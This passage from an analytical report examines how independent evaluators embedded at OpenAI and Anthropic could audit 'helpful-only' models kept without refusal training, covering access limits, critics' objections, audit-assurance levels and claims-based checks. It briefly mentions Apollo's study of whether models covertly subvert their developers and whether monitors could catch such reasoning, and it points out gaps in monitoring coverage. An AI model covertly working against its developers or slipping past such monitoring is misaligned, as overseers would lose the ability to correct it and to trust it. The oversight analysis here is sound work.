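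An attestation would be most useful if it were specific enough to be proved false, such as "OpenAI deleted both copies of this model on 16 March." If a copy turned up later, OpenAI would have made a false formal statement to its assessor, Apollo, and Apollo would know which of its conclusions to withdraw.

### Criticism of both arrangements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, described their access as very narrow in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss the company's business only with approved colleagues and couldn't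 use Slack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

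The critics are right that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. A lack of standards may explain why OpenAI started small, but Altman knew there were no standards when he made the promise. But as Mowshowitz points out, nobody forced OpenAI to admit credible evaluators at all. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

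Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors may examine. The objection is fair, but it applies to some extent to every voluntary arrangement, including Anthropic's. An evaluator with no legal right of access has to accept some conditions to get it, but can insist on publishing them, as Apollo and Transluce have done.

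The lack of access to Slack makes it especially hard to trace an exemption. Companies often make small decisions in chat, and a manager's reply of "fine, use the version without refusals" may be the only record of approval. An assessor limited to formal documents couldn't tell whether anyone had approved the exemption.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a different complaint about Anthropic's scheme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave something important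 unread.

Krell is probably right that six people can't review everything Anthropic does, but they could review its exemptions. If each entry takes one person a day, six people could test a sample of 47 register entries in about eight working days. METR has enough staff for this if it makes exemptions a priority and Anthropic gives it the records.

### Whether any evaluator would see an exemption

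Each evaluator's announced job gives some idea of what it might come across.

| Evaluator | Announced job | What it might learn about exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Potentially most of what is in the records, if it asks for them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter | Which unsafeguarded models the tests used, but probably not where the copies are |
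| Apollo at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Some training runs that removed refusals, if OpenAI includes them |
| METR at OpenAI | Assess behaviour in one large training run, and probably monitoring | Saved checkpoints from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review tests of alignment | At least one internal-only model |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Little, except by accident |

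METR has the widest remit at Anthropic, because "safety practices" can easily include who approves a helpful-only model and when somebody deletes it. It would need to ask for records beyond those the risk assessment teams normally use, such as storage inventories and backup logs, which those teams may have no reason to look at. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but that isn't quite enough to check that no model is missing from the records, because the company itself may have forgotten one.

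METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower, covering a single training run. If OpenAI still makes its helpful-only versions in a separate stage of training, that run probably doesn't include them. METR can sample relevant checkpoints from the run, and some may have few safeguards because training hasn't finished. But it will study them as evidence about behaviour, and nobody has asked it to find out how long OpenAI keeps them.

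Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. Companies don't release their helpful-only models, so if Transluce found a serious problem with one, it could tell only OpenAI and the board committee. That would still be useful, because the committee could order the model deleted. But the public wouldn't learn of the problem, and might assume that a favourable report on the released models applied to all of OpenAI's models.

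METR ran into a related limit in an exercise with several companies earlier in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. A company could honestly leave out a helpful-only version of last year's model, because it would not be among the most capable. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

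### Turning an exemption into a claim

Apollo's method could be useful here, even though its subject is different. It starts from four claims, which it will try to assess in two stages:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

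An evaluator who starts from a claim has to decide what evidence would count against it. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess, so that readers don't assume they were answered satisfactorily.

Apollo can verify the third claim only if it knows about every internal use. Suppose OpenAI ran 40 internal deployments and had monitoring records for 37. Apollo could read all the records, find no subversion, and still not know whether the claim was true, because the other three might be the kind of test that OpenAI ran without monitoring in July. Apollo would need a completeness test before it could accept the claim, but it could still report that it had found no subversion in the 37 deployments with records.

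An evaluator could handle exemptions the same way, with claims such as these:

- Every model without refusal training is in the register.
- Someone outside the team approved each one before anybody used it.
- Staff deleted each one by its expiry date, or somebody with authority extended the date.

One unregistered file would disprove the first claim. The evaluator could test the other two with the same logs and deletion records that an internal auditor would use. If the company refused access to backups, the evaluator could accept the first two claims, say that it could not assess the third, and explain why. This would be much more informative than calling the company's controls "broadly adequate".

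If a company has never made such claims, an evaluator has nothing to test, which is a good reason to ask the company to make them. OpenAI already expects safety documents for its large training runs and is giving Transluce access to some of them. A section listing every version without safeguards would fit well in those documents.

### Measuring the access against two standards

Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe evaluators' access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), which is separate from their proposal on internal deployment. They consider how an evaluator can use the model, how much the company reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator gets. At the lowest level, the evaluator can only send requests to the model and read its answers, and gets little background information. At the middle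 level, the evaluator can see some of the model's internal activity and gets substantial information. At the highest level, the evaluator can examine the model's weights and internal activity and gets comprehensive information.

Transluce has roughly the middle level of access, since it can see models' raw reasoning, test results and safety documents. Goodfire's work on model internals probably needs close to the highest level for the models it studies. Six weeks is short for either kind of work. But Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they describe how well an evaluator can examine a given model. An evaluator could have the highest level of access to one model and never learn that the company had ten others. Adding a fourth consideration, whether the evaluator chose the model from a complete list, would make the scheme more useful for auditing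 what a company holds.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of leading models and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

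OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and Transluce seem closest to the first level, since each covers selected systems for a fixed period. METR's arrangement with Anthropic could reach the second level if METR's staff stay, work across the company and rely less on what managers tell them. Neither company's scheme is close to the top level. An evaluator who works on the company's laptops and gets files from the company's systems would struggle to detect a determined effort to hide a model.

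For exemptions, catching ordinary mistakes is probably more urgent than guarding against deliberate deception. The 2026 failures that came to light mostly involved misunderstandings, missing monitoring, and checkpoints that the first search missed. A fairly ordinary audit could catch many of these, and it could begin soon because METR already has people and laptops inside Anthropic. By the end of November, neither that team nor OpenAI's new assessors appear to have published a report. METR's November findings about Anthropic's research speed came from earlier work, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded scheme. The first reports will show whether the evaluators asked for a list of unsafeguarded models and, if so, whether they got one.
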